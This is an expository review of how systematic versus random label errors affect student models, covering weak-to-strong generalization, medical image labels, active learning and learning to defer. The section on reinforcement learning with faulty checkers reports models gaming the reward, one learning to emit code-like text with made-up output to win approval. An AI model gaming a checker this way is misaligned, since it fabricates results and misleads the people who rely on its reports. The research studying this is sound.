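The most direct experiment on the rule is in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The OpenAI researchers wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered. A student that does no better than its weak teacher scores 0%, and one that does as well as the same model trained on correct labels scores 100%.

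In the appendix, they kept the accuracy of the labels constant and changed the kind of error. They ran science questions from a dataset called SciQ through a mid-sized model and recorded its features, the numbers it uses internally to represent each question. The teachers and the student were linear classifiers. Each teacher used only the first k features, while the student used them all, so the student could reproduce any teacher exactly by ignoring the rest. The teachers learned from 10,000 correctly labelled questions and then labelled the remaining 13,000 for the student.

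The student was hardly more accurate than its teachers. It agreed with them considerably more often than they were right, so it had learned many of their mistakes. Burns and colleagues then randomly flipped enough of the correct labels to match each teacher's accuracy. A student trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels themselves.

They also mixed the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a teacher with 300 features. The student's accuracy returned to roughly that of the teacher before the flips, because the student had removed the random errors but kept the teacher's own mistakes. In theory, the same holds for the fixed-error teacher. Flipping 10% of its labels at random would leave only 74% of them correct, and a student trained on them could get back to 80% accuracy but no higher.

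In a larger test with full language models and several datasets, Burns and colleagues again held the error rate constant but placed the wrong labels on random questions, on the longest or shortest ones, or on those that were hardest or easiest for a well-trained model. The share of the gap recovered varied enormously. The student soon began to copy errors on the longest questions, but with random errors it often kept improving throughout training.

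In the most extreme version, the researchers added a sentence to every question that stated the weak teacher's answer, so the student could copy it without understanding the question. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. They also tried an extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when these contradict the labels. With this term, the share recovered rose to about 80% on the original questions but was only about 5% on the altered ones.

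### Randomness depends on the learner

Imagine a radiologist who always misreads scans from one old machine, which takes a random fifth of all scans. Her errors are completely systematic. But if the student has no information about which machine took a scan, 20% of the labels on every kind of scan are wrong with no pattern it can detect, just as they would be with the random teacher. The student can match her labels only 80% of the time, but it can learn to read every scan correctly.

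Adding the machine's name to the data would let the student match her labels on every scan, including the wrong ones, and its accuracy would fall to 80%. Leaving the name out does not always prevent this. If the old machine takes 60% of all chest scans, most chest scans will have wrong labels, and the student will learn the error anyway.

In an image experiment by Burns and colleagues, a student outperformed a teacher whose mistakes were not random. The teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image. It was right on 56.6% of test images. The student was a linear classifier built on features from a newer network that had learned from unlabeled images. It reached 64.2% when trained only on AlexNet's answers and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. AlexNet's mistakes presumably followed patterns that the student's features could not easily express,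 so some of them averaged out like noise.

On language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that larger student models agreed less often with their teachers' errors, even though their ability to represent more patterns could help them copy mistakes. A plausible reason is that a large model has already learned a lot about the task from its earlier training, which makes the truth easier to learn than a small teacher model's mistakes. The researchers warn that human teachers may be different, because future models will have learned from a great deal of human writing and may be very good at predicting what people get wrong.

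Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for the simplest case. The answers are numbers, the loss is the squared error, and the student can represent only certain patterns. Split the teacher's error into the part that fits those patterns, e_in, and the part that doesn't, e_out. Then

teacher's error = ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖²

student's error = A + ‖e_in‖²

Here A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student reproduces all of e_in and none of e_out, so it has lower error than its teacher exactly when ‖e_out‖² exceeds A.

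In one of Li and Cai's examples, the teacher's error is 5 in two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers could arise if A were 2 and the teacher's error had one component of size 4 and another of size 1. The student's error would then be 2 + 1 = 3 if it filtered out the larger component, and 2 + 4 = 6, worse than the teacher's, if it filtered out the smaller one. Li and Cai conclude that accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing among teachers. The best teacher for a given student may make large errors that the student cannot learn.

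Their formula assumes that the student's output depends linearly on its labels and that its features stay fixed during training, so it doesn't cover most language models, whose features change during fine-tuning.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked when a student can beat a teacher that itself learned from noisy data. Their teacher is a linear model fitted with a penalty on large weights, a method called ridge regression. Too small a penalty lets the teacher fit chance patterns in its data. Too large a penalty makes its predictions too timid. In their setting, the best penalty is

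λ* = σ² · d / n

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the teacher's data, d is the number of features and n is the number of examples. With 500 features, 1,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, it is 0.5.

The student learns from the teacher's predictions on new cases and has its own penalty. If the teacher's penalty was λ* or higher, the student can never outperform the teacher, because its own penalty further shrinks predictions that were already shrunk enough or too much. If the teacher's penalty was too small, a student with more examples than features can always outperform the teacher by using a small enough penalty. A student with fewer examples than features can do so only under some conditions and within a limited range of penalties.

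The overconfident teacher's errors began as noise in its training data, but they now recur because the same input always produces the same prediction. The student can still reduce them, so whether an error recurs matters less here than whether the student's tendencies happen to counteract it.

Moniri and Hassani describe two other ways a student can outperform its teacher. A student whose penalty suits the task better can beat even a perfectly tuned teacher. A student that has already learned the hard part of a task from earlier training can learn the easy part from a teacher that never learned the hard part. In practice, students of weak teachers still tend to perform worse than models trained on correct labels, according to the review of earlier work in *Trust Functions* (2026).

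### Equal error rates on medical images

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, compared systematic and random errors on three sets of medical images. Their teacher was BiomedCLIP, an AI model trained on figures and captions from medical papers. They trained image classifiers on its labels and a small number of expert labels. For comparison, they replaced BiomedCLIP's labels with correct ones, then flipped enough at random to match BiomedCLIP's error rate.

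The scores in the table are AUC values, which give the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Every model in the table also had 100 expert labels.

| Images | Teacher's labels | Share wrong | AUC with BiomedCLIP's errors | AUC with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node tissue, cancer or not | 50,000 | 27.2% | 0.847 | 0.958 |
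| Skin lesions, eight types | 5,000 | 20.5% | 0.605 | 0.798 |
| Chest X-rays, 15 labels | 5,000 | 28.3% | 0.619 | 0.575 |

On the tissue and skin images, random errors did far less damage than BiomedCLIP's errors. Training a larger student on BiomedCLIP's labels did not help. On the tissue images, six student networks with 8 to 89 million parameters all scored between 0.841 and 0.865, close to BiomedCLIP's own 0.84.

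The chest X-rays reversed the result because most of the conditions are rare. If 1% of 5,000 patients have a condition, flipping 28.3% of the labels at random leaves about 36 of the 50 sick patients correctly labelled, along with about 1,400 healthy patients labelled as sick. BiomedCLIP had judged only whether each X-ray looked abnormal, and the researchers applied that one judgement to all 15 labels. This was crude, but it concentrated the positive labels on sick people. In theory, a model trained on randomly flipped labels should still do better here with enough X-rays, because each label is more likely to be right than wrong, but 5,000 X-rays were too few.

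One of the 15 labels was "no finding", for which an abnormality score ranks images in the wrong order. A student trained on BiomedCLIP's labels and only 50 expert labels scored 0.284 on it. Reversing the student's ranking would give 0.716, so a consistently wrong teacher can be quite informative to someone who knows it is wrong. But a student trained on the labels as they stand does not make that correction.

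Adding labels with systematic errors can also make a model worse if it already has enough good data. On the tissue images, adding 50,000 of BiomedCLIP's labels to 10 expert labels raised the AUC from 0.579 to 0.846, but adding the same 50,000 to 5,000 expert labels lowered it from 0.970 to 0.874. Xu and colleagues suggest adding the AI's labels only while the model trained on expert labels scores below the AI on a small set of checked cases. This rule correctly predicted whether the AI's labels would help or hurt in 39 of 42 comparisons. Their teacher was an AI model, and human errors may be less uniform.

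### When the student can seek out the errors

In the experiments so far, the student had no influence on the cases it learned from. A model has some influence when it helps determine which cases get labelled, and much more in reinforcement learning. To teach a language model mathematics with reinforcement learning, developers have it write several answers to each question. An automatic checker marks each answer, and training makes the approved kinds of answer more frequent. If the checker wrongly approves a certain kind of answer, the model will produce that kind more often.

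In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained two small language models on sums with decimals, using deliberately faulty checkers. With a correct checker, the models went from solving about 20% of the sums to about 90%. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. Even a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English only delayed learning, and one model switched to Chinese and then learned to add.

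Wrong approvals that followed a pattern did lasting harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a final score of 85.6% with a correct checker. When the checker approved any answer containing the word "Certainly", progress stalled and the score ended at 64.3%. Performance collapsed to 0.6% when the word was "python". A model that opened with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, whereas the "python" model learned to write something that looked like code and make up its output.

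The checker's initial error rate predicted little about how well the model learned. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues had the checker approve wrong answers that were close to the right one on either side, and learning stalled. When the checker approved only those on one side, it made fewer wrong approvals at the start, but the results were worse. Every wrong approval now pushed the model in the same direction.

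Random errors can harm this kind of training. If the checker approves wrong answers at rate ρ₊ and rejects right ones at rate ρ₋, the learning signal is multiplied by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, which is 1 − 2η when both rates equal η. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after normal training. A different model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

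### Why shared mistakes survive a vote

Suppose nine annotators are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 98% of the time. Now suppose each annotator is still right 80% of the time, but half of their errors come from a shared misconception that makes all nine wrong on the same 10% of cases. Each errs independently on about 11% of the rest. The vote removes nearly all of the independent errors but none of the shared ones, so it is right 90% of the time, even with ninety annotators.

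Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI models, acting as judges, provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. In the usual formula for correlated votes, n votes with a correlation of r between each pair are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. By this formula, nine votes are worth two when r is about 0.44. At that correlation, no number of additional judges could ever be worth more than 2.3.

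Checking whether the annotators agree does not reveal the problem, because in the example above they are unanimous on exactly the cases they all get wrong. Dawid and Skene's method assumes independent errors, so it would accept their wrong labels as correct.

Li and Cai proved a general version of this point. If the truth changed by some amount and every teacher's error changed by the opposite amount, all the labels would stay the same. The labels therefore contain information about how the teachers' errors differ, but not about the error they have in common. In one of their examples, there are two possible worlds, and each of two teachers gives the same labels in both. A student trained by one of them is better than that teacher in one world and worse in the other, and no amount of unlabelled data would be enough to tell which world is real.

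Someone has to check some cases against the truth. The number of checks needed to decide how much to trust each teacher depends on how many teachers there are and how their errors are related, not on the size of the student model.

Sources can share an error because one copied it from another, and their agreement is then weak evidence. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of the optical properties of crystals, built from published papers, and lists errors copied from one paper into later ones among the hazards. The laws of physics provide a check that does not depend on agreement between papers. When Manoj and colleagues audited 112 values that their software had accepted from three papers, they found 30 defective. Simple tests caught 21 of these, mostly by applying the rules of crystal symmetry, which determine which values must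 be zero.

### Which kind of mistakes do people make?

Answering this question requires many human decisions with known correct answers, and simple chess endings provide them. Computers have solved every position with at most six pieces, so we know for certain whether a move throws away a win or a draw. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) uses 24.6 million decisions in such positions by amateurs on a chess server and 880,000 by top players. It tries to predict blunders from the player's rating, the time left on the clock and the difficulty of the position.

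Their main measure of difficulty was the share of legal moves that are blunders. They tested the predictions on 600,000 amateur decisions, half of them blunders, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Information used | Blunders and good moves correctly told apart |
|---|---|
| Time left | 53% |
| Ratings of the two players | 55% |
| Share of moves that are blunders | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
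| Difficulty, ratings and time | 75% |

Human mistakes therefore cluster on hard positions. Top players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions where 90% of the available moves were blunders than amateurs rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were. The model was better than people at predicting these mistakes. When 720 chess players were shown pairs of positions and asked which one had led to a blunder, they were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the model.

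This clustering is difficulty-dependent noise, which does not by itself stop a student from surpassing its teachers. The test set makes blunders look much more common than they are because the researchers removed most of the good moves. Before that, blunders made up only about 4.5% of the decisions. At that rate, if the model is equally accurate on blunders and good moves, only about one in eight of the decisions it flags as blunders would be blunders. So even in positions that look dangerous, players usually avoid the mistake, and a student that learned the most frequent move would avoid it too.

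A simple formula fits the data quite well. It assumes that a player is c times as likely to choose any given good move as any given blunder, with c about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. If only one of 20 legal moves is good, the formula gives an amateur a 44% chance of playing it and about a 3% chance of playing each blunder. The amateur therefore blunders 56% of the time, but still plays the good move far more often than any single blunder. The formula's weakness is that it treats all blunders as equally likely. The original Maia model's success at predicting exact mistakes suggests that some blunders attract many more players than others.

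Anderson and colleagues found that, contrary to the general pattern, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones in several of the most common positions. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, because stronger players are less careless. They may have learned a rule of thumb that works in most endings but fails in these. If so, the error is systematic and shared, and a model trained on strong players' games is likely to learn it if most of those players make it.

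The researchers separately analyzed 25 positions with more than 500 recorded blunders each. With the position fixed, ratings and time together predicted blunders correctly 63% of the time. The incorrect predictions could be due to chance or to lasting differences between players that ratings don't capture. The researchers did not compare the same player's decisions in the same position, so they could not separate these explanations.

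Repeat studies suggest that medical experts make both random and consistent mistakes. A student model has the most noise to remove on the images the experts disagreed about. But on the mammograms that most radiologists misread fairly consistently, a student would learn the mistake, and a second radiologist would probably make the same one.

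## Why do uncertainty-aware methods lose their advantage when labels are noisy?

People tend to make mistakes on hard cases, and a model is often least certain about the same cases. Methods that use a model's uncertainty to decide when to consult a person therefore tend to select the cases where people's answers are least reliable. This is a problem for both active learning, in which a model chooses which cases people label during its training, and deferral, in which a trained model passes some cases to an expert instead of deciding them itself.

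The usual form of active learning is uncertainty sampling. The student trains on a few labels, estimates probabilities for the unlabelled cases, gets labels for the cases where its predictions are least certain, then retrains and repeats. For yes/no decisions, the least certain cases are those with probabilities closest to 50%. The reasoning is that a label is wasted if the student could already have predicted it.

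### Searching for a threshold

Suppose a blood test gives a number between 0 and 1, and a patient has a disease whenever the number exceeds an unknown threshold. A student wants to find the threshold to within 0.001, so there are 1,000 intervals where it could be. The student can ask a teacher whether a patient with a given number has the disease. If the teacher never errs, the student can ask about a patient at 0.5, then about one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Ten answers are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. This binary search is uncertainty sampling at its best, because the student is always least sure about the midpoint.

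When patients are chosen at random, only the nearest labelled patient on each side of the threshold helps locate it. The gap between those two is about 2/m after m labels, so the student needs about 2,000 labels.

A plain binary search can't recover from a wrong answer. If the threshold is 0.3 and the teacher wrongly calls the patient at 0.5 healthy, the student rules out every threshold below 0.5. Even if all later answers are correct, the search will converge to 0.5 instead of 0.3.

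A noise-aware search gives each of the 1,000 intervals a probability and never rules any of them out. It queries the point that has half the total probability on either side. If η = 0.2, it then multiplies the probabilities of the intervals that fit the answer by 1.6 and those of the others by 0.4. A wrong answer lowers the true interval's probability, but later correct answers raise it again. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) credits this method to Horstein, who analysed it as a way to send a number over an unreliable channel.

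The number of answers such a search needs is roughly

log₂ n / (1 − H(η))

where n is the number of intervals and H(η) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability η. The denominator is the information in one answer, which falls from 1 bit without noise to 0.278 bits at η = 0.2 and 0.029 bits at η = 0.4. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that no method with a small chance of failure can do much better on average. The last column of the table multiplies 2,000 by 1/(1 − 2η)², the general cost of noise, and is only a rough guide.

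| Noise rate η | Chance that plain binary search gets ten correct answers | Answers needed by a noise-aware search | Labels needed on random cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 2,000 |
| 0.2 | 11% | 36 | 5,600 |
| 0.4 | 0.6% | 343 | 50,000 |

More reliable results require more answers. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, quote a 1974 formula that includes the chance of failure. By this formula, being right 95% of the time takes an average of 59 answers at η = 0.2 and 512 at η = 0.4. Asking each of the ten original questions 13 times and taking the majority answer would use 130 answers at η = 0.2 and still fail about 7% of the time.

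Constant noise therefore leaves most of the advantage intact if the student allows for it. With no noise, the noise-aware search needs about 200 times fewer labels than random sampling, and at η = 0.4 it still needs about 150 times fewer. But this requires that the student know the noise rate and that the teacher's errors be independent. Most of the questions concern patients close to the threshold, and a teacher who consistently misjudges those patients would give the same wrong answer each time.

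### When noise rises near the boundary

Real teachers usually err more often near the threshold. Gretta and Price give the example of finding the dose of a substance that kills half a population. The outcome is nearly certain far from that dose, but almost a coin toss close to it.

In this version of the problem, the probability that the teacher answers "yes" rises steadily from one position to the next, and the student looks for a position where it is within ε of 50%. This takes roughly ln n/(2ε²) answers, where n is the number of positions. With 1,000 positions, the student needs about 345 answers to find one where the probability is between 40% and 60%, about 1,400 for between 45% and 55%, and about 34,500 for between 49% and 51%.

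Stopping early barely reduces the student's agreement with the teacher, because near the threshold neither answer matches the teacher much more than half the time. It can reduce accuracy more, because if each case has a correct answer, the student gets every case between its estimate and the true threshold wrong.

Choosing which cases to label still helps here, but each gain in precision takes many more labels. Suppose the probability of a "yes" rises in a straight line through 50% at the threshold. Halving the student's error then takes about four times as many labels if all the cases are near the threshold, and about eight times as many if the cases are random, because the share of random cases close enough to help also halves. Under constant noise of 20%, the noise-aware search could halve its error with only about four additional answers.

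A student model that assumes the shape of the curve, as logistic regression does, can also learn from cases far from the threshold, so it gains less from choosing its cases. Real tasks also have many features, which makes the boundary a surface rather than a single point. The huge savings in the threshold example are therefore a poor guide to what active learning achieves in practice.

### Ambiguous or merely unexplored?

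The student may predict a probability of 50% because the case is ambiguous or because it has not yet learned about cases of that kind. A label helps much more in the second situation, but uncertainty sampling doesn't distinguish between the two.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a score that separates the two. They called it BALD, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. The student keeps many hypotheses that fit the labels so far, instead of one model, and scores each case x by

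H[y | x, D] − E_θ[ H[y | x, θ] ]

The first term is the entropy of the student's overall prediction, given the data D. The second is the average entropy of the individual hypotheses' predictions, where each hypothesis is denoted θ. A case scores highly when the hypotheses are each confident but disagree. The score equals the mutual information between the label and the hypotheses, which is how much we expect to learn from the label about which hypothesis is right.

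Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. For one case, both give "yes" a probability of 50%, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For another, one hypothesis gives "yes" 99% and the other 1%. The overall prediction is 50% in both cases, so uncertainty sampling treats them as equally useful, but the second case's score is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits.

The student may even learn more from a case it is fairly sure of than from the hard case that uncertainty sampling would choose. If it gives even odds on a hard case, and the teacher errs on 40% of such cases, the label provides 0.029 bits of information. If it gives the correct answer a 90% probability on an easier case, and the teacher errs on 2% of such cases, the label provides 0.38 bits, or 13 times as much.

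If every label is equally likely to be wrong and the hypotheses otherwise give definite answers, the second term of the BALD score is the same for every case. BALD then ranks cases exactly as uncertainty sampling does. Its advantage over uncertainty sampling comes from noise that varies between cases.

Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD against eight other methods on three artificial and eight real classification datasets. One artificial dataset had a block of noisy points on the boundary between the classes. Sampling by entropy did poorly there. So did a method that picks the cases on which several models' votes are closest, because votes don't show how confident each model is. On many of the real datasets, sampling by entropy did as well as BALD, which the researchers took as a sign that these datasets contained little noise. On average, BALD needed the fewest labels to come close to the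 accuracy of a model trained on the whole pool.

BALD's success depends on how well the hypotheses represent the noise. In large neural networks, developers often approximate the set of hypotheses by randomly switching off parts of one network. The estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty that Kirchhof and colleagues reviewed were so strongly correlated that subtracting one from the other might leave little information for choosing which examples to label. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) raises a different objection, that BALD selects the examples whose labels would reveal the most about the model's parameters, but some parameters hardly affect the predictions that users care about.

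Another approach is to exclude poor models from the vote. Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick (2025), in *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning*, argue that a random forest, which combines many randomly varied decision trees, includes trees that fit the data badly, and that their disagreements can steer the student towards noisy cases. They kept only trees whose performance was close to the best, and counted trees that classify the data identically as a single tree. They report accuracy gains of up to 20% across five datasets. This removes disagreement caused by bad trees, but good trees can still disagree about an ambiguous case.

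### Choosing with exact probabilities

Researchers usually can't check how much of a model's uncertainty comes from ambiguity, because nobody knows the true class probabilities for a photograph. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) got around this by using generated images whose class probabilities can be computed exactly. They trained a separate generative model, called a normalizing flow, on real images from each class. Each flow can compute the exact probability density of any image under its class, and comparing these densities across classes gives the exact probability that a generated image belongs to each one.

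The researchers could then measure a classifier's epistemic error on every image as KL(p‖q), the gap between its probabilities and the true ones. They compared three ways of choosing images to label from a 1,000-class world based on the ImageNet dataset: at random, by the entropy of the classifier's prediction, and by this exact gap. With the same number of labels, choosing by the gap raised accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing by entropy. It also needed 47.8% fewer labels to reach the same intermediate level of performance.

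In a second world with only cats, dogs and wild animals, all three methods ended at about 97% to 98% accuracy. Even a perfect classifier would misclassify 0.23% of those images, compared with 4.03% in the ImageNet world, so the methods had little ambiguity to avoid and little room to improve.

Khorasani and colleagues conclude that entropy is a poor guide when ambiguity is high. Their experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of separating the two uncertainties, because the exact gap also reveals confident mistakes. If a classifier gives 99% to a wrong class and 1% to the right one, the entropy of its prediction is only 0.08 bits, but the gap is 6.6 bits when the true answer is certain. A real classifier could not find such an image without already knowing the answer. They describe the result as an upper bound on what uncertainty-based active learning can achieve.

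### Hard cases and bad labels

Difficulty-dependent noise could hurt uncertainty sampling in two ways. Uncertainty sampling may collect more wrong labels than random sampling, and wrong labels may do more damage on hard cases than on others. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) tested both possibilities on three public datasets: 569 breast tumours, 1,372 banknotes and 19,020 events from MAGIC, a telescope that detects gamma rays.

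Uy trained logistic regression models on each dataset with 100 random seeds, which varied the split between training and test data. Each model started with 20 correct labels and added more in batches of five until it had 120. One version selected the cases with predicted probabilities closest to 50%, and the other selected cases at random. The main score was balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes), averaged over all label counts from 20 to 120. The test labels were always the original ones.

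With clean labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling by 1.45 points on the banknotes, 1.77 on the tumours and 1.09 on the telescope data. These gains are modest and depend on the budget. In a longer run on the tumours, the advantage peaked at 2.47 points with 35 labels and fell to 0.27 with 400. By then the students had labelled most of the 455 available tumours, so they were learning from nearly the same data.

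Uy then added noise at eight average rates from 2.5% to 30%. One condition used random flips, and the other used difficulty-dependent noise in which each label's chance of flipping stayed below 45%. A separate random forest trained on clean labels supplied the difficulty scores, so they did not depend on which examples were hard for the student.

On the tumour dataset, difficulty-dependent noise reduced the advantage of uncertainty sampling by 0.84 to 1.26 points more than random flips did at every noise rate from 2.5% to 20%. There was no reliable difference at 25% or 30%, or at any rate on the other two datasets. Uncertainty sampling never fell below random sampling in average score. Its weakest result against random sampling was on the tumour dataset with 30% difficulty-dependent noise, where it was 0.24 points behind after 120 labels (confidence interval −1.33 to 0.91).

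The effect may fade at high noise rates because of the study's design. Every flip probability had to stay below 45%, so the noise became more even across labels as its average rose. If the average difficulty score were 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, average noise of 10% would mean flipping 2% of the easiest labels and 42% of the hardest. Average noise of 30% would mean flipping 27% and 44%, which is much closer to random flips.

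To test whether wrong labels do more damage on hard cases, Uy ran uncertainty sampling again with labels flipped at random, at a rate set to give the student the same share of wrong labels, on average, as difficulty-dependent noise had. If errors on hard cases were especially harmful, the student with difficulty-dependent noise should have done worse, but it did not do reliably worse on any dataset. On the telescope data it did better, by 1.38 points at 10% noise and 1.89 points at 15%.

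Uy could not identify what caused this reversal. One possibility is that logistic regression penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a wrong label on an easy case can shift the decision boundary more than a wrong label on a borderline one. The control matched the share of wrong labels only at the end of training and only on average across seeds. It is evidence against a large, general penalty for errors on hard cases, but a small one could have gone undetected.

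In one comparison, the choice of score mattered more than the noise. On clean telescope data with 120 labels, uncertainty sampling raised balanced accuracy by 1.12 points but made the model worse at ranking events. When Uy let the model mistake 1% of background events for gamma rays, it found 3.2 percentage points fewer real gamma rays than a model trained on random cases, and 9.2 points fewer when the limit was 10%. Astronomers who use this telescope care about low false-alarm rates, so random sampling was the better choice for them even without noise.

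The study covers one simple type of model, three tabular datasets and simulated errors. It also assumes 20 trusted labels at the start and a teacher who is more likely to be right than wrong on every case. Its results therefore apply to mild difficulty-dependent noise, and do not show what happens when labels on the hardest cases are nearly worthless.

### When uncertainty sampling does worse than random

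*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues, 2025) simulated noise that was heavily concentrated on uncertain cases. It gave each simulated annotator a baseline accuracy a between 0.5 and 0.95 and multiplied the chance of error, 1 − a, by the entropy of the student's prediction. The label was always wrong if the product was 0.2 or more, and always right otherwise.

When cases were assigned to annotators at random, entropy sampling had a lower F-score than random sampling on four of five datasets. In detecting spam emails, for example, entropy sampling scored 0.879, compared with 0.904 for random sampling. The differences were mostly small, and entropy sampling scored slightly higher on the fifth dataset.

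The rule used in the simulation explains much of this result. On a yes/no case with even odds, every annotator whose baseline accuracy was below about 71% gave the wrong answer. These made up 47% of annotators drawn evenly from the permitted range, so labels on the most uncertain cases were almost as uninformative as coin tosses. A second, harsher rule made about 83% of annotators wrong on such cases. Under this rule, nearly all the methods did very badly, and on the emails entropy sampling scored 0.14, compared with 0.23 for random sampling.

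The simulation also makes the teacher's errors depend on the student's current uncertainty. But a human annotator may find a case easy even when a half-trained model does not. Uy measures difficulty with a separate model, which is more realistic in this respect.

Ahadi and colleagues got a different result when they based the noise on real people's labels. They used 700 music clips in ten genres, labelled by 44 online workers who were right 73% of the time on average. Entropy sampling scored 0.671 and random sampling 0.650, even though the fitted noise was higher for more uncertain clips. The workers had labelled less than a tenth of the possible worker-clip pairs, so the researchers had to simulate most of the answers. Still, this is the more relevant of their experiments for someone hiring annotators, and it agrees with Uy's finding that uncertainty sampling can tolerate moderate noise.

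Sending uncertain cases to the most accurate workers raised the score on the music clips from 0.671 to 0.690. Ahadi and colleagues also developed a method that avoids cases where the expected noise is too high. It did far better than its competitors in the simulations, scoring 0.778 on a heart-disease dataset where random sampling scored 0.404. But the researchers acknowledge that its limit for acceptable noise was the same 0.2 that determined which labels were wrong. On the music clips, which had no such match, it scored 0.682, slightly below the simpler method's 0.690.

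### Which cases should a model defer?

The classic rule for deferral comes from C. K. Chow's 1970 analysis of systems that can decline to answer. Under this rule, a model answers a case only if its confidence is above a fixed threshold. This works well if the expert who receives the remaining cases is equally reliable on all of them.

In learning to defer, the system also estimates how reliable the expert is on each case. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the best possible rule, which is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right on the case as the model's top answer. If there is a penalty for consulting the expert, the expert's probability of being right must be higher by at least that penalty.

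An invented example shows how much the expert's pattern of errors matters. A model decides 1,000 cases. It errs on 35% of the 200 cases it is least certain of and on 5% of the other 800, which makes 110 errors. The budget is enough to send 200 cases to an expert who is wrong on 10% of all cases.

| Expert's errors | Total errors if the 200 least certain cases go to the expert | Total errors if 200 random cases go to the expert |
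|---|---|---|
| 10% on every case | 60 | 108 |
| 30% on hard cases, 5% on the rest | 100 | 108 |
| 40% on hard cases, 2.5% on the rest | 120 | 108 |

In the first row, the expert makes 20 errors on the deferred cases and the model makes 40 on the rest. In the second, the expert has the same overall accuracy but makes 60 errors on the deferred cases, which removes most of the benefit of choosing those cases to defer. In the third, Chow's rule produces more errors than leaving every case to the model. A system that accounted for this expert's pattern of errors would defer 200 of the easy cases instead, for a total of 105 errors.

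Whether the expert's errors are random matters in training, but it doesn't affect these totals because the system asks about each case only once. It would matter if the system could ask again. In the second row, a majority vote of three independent answers would cut the expert's error rate on hard cases from 30% to 21.6% and the total from 100 errors to about 83. The vote wouldn't help if the expert made the same mistakes every time.

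Learning to defer requires evidence about the expert, which is harder to get when the expert is noisy. In the second row, the expert is only five points better than the model on the hard cases. A developer would need about 340 hard cases with known answers to estimate the expert's error rate with a standard error of half that gap. In the first row, where the gap is 25 points, about six cases would be enough.

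Noisy training labels can also distort the model's confidence. A student of the random teacher can be right on every case, but if it learns accurate probabilities for the teacher's labels, it will be only 80% confident in each answer. A rule that defers whenever confidence is below 90% would send every case back to the teacher, cutting accuracy from 100% to 80%.

### Weak and inconsistent experts

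Many experiments on deferral use simulated experts whose strengths are easy to learn. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) simulated ten experts for each of three image datasets. On the two datasets with ten classes, each expert was always right on eight classes and gave a random wrong answer on the other two. The researchers deliberately chose an accuracy of about 80%, observing that a system rarely defers to experts who are too weak and that almost perfect experts make the model redundant.

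The system, trained on a small number of each expert's past decisions, learned to defer nearly as well as one trained on all of them. This is encouraging, but the task suits the method because the experts' errors follow the classes exactly, so a system that can recognise the class can also tell whether the expert will be right. The errors of an expert who is somewhat less reliable on blurred or unusual images would be harder to predict.

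Adding experts can make a system less accurate even when each new one knows something useful. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on ImageNet and gave it access to simulated dog experts. Each expert was right on 85% of images of its own five breeds and 75% of images of other dogs, and guessed on everything else. The system's accuracy fell as they added experts, even though an extra expert can never reduce accuracy under the best possible rule for using the experts, because the system can ignore it.

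Liu and colleagues traced the problem to the usual training method, which treats "defer to expert 1", "defer to expert 2" and so on as additional classes. In effect, this divides the probability of each real class by one plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. Suppose the two most likely classes have probabilities of 60% and 30%. With one expert who is right 80% of the time, these shrink to 33% and 17%. With ten such experts, they shrink to 6.7% and 3.3%, making it harder for the model to learn which class is more likely. Like label noise, this narrows the gap between the right answer and the alternatives without changing their order. To fix this, Liu and colleagues credit only one expert for each training case, the one the system trusts most among those who were right.

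An expert's reliability can also change after the system is in use. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that handles cases one at a time while the set of available experts changes. The feedback shows only whether the answer the system used was right, so it gives no information about experts who weren't consulted. The method therefore sometimes chooses at random among answering the case itself and deferring to each available expert. Under certain assumptions, its average loss provably approaches that of the best fixed rule of the same type. The bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/3) after T cases, so halving it takes eight times as many cases.

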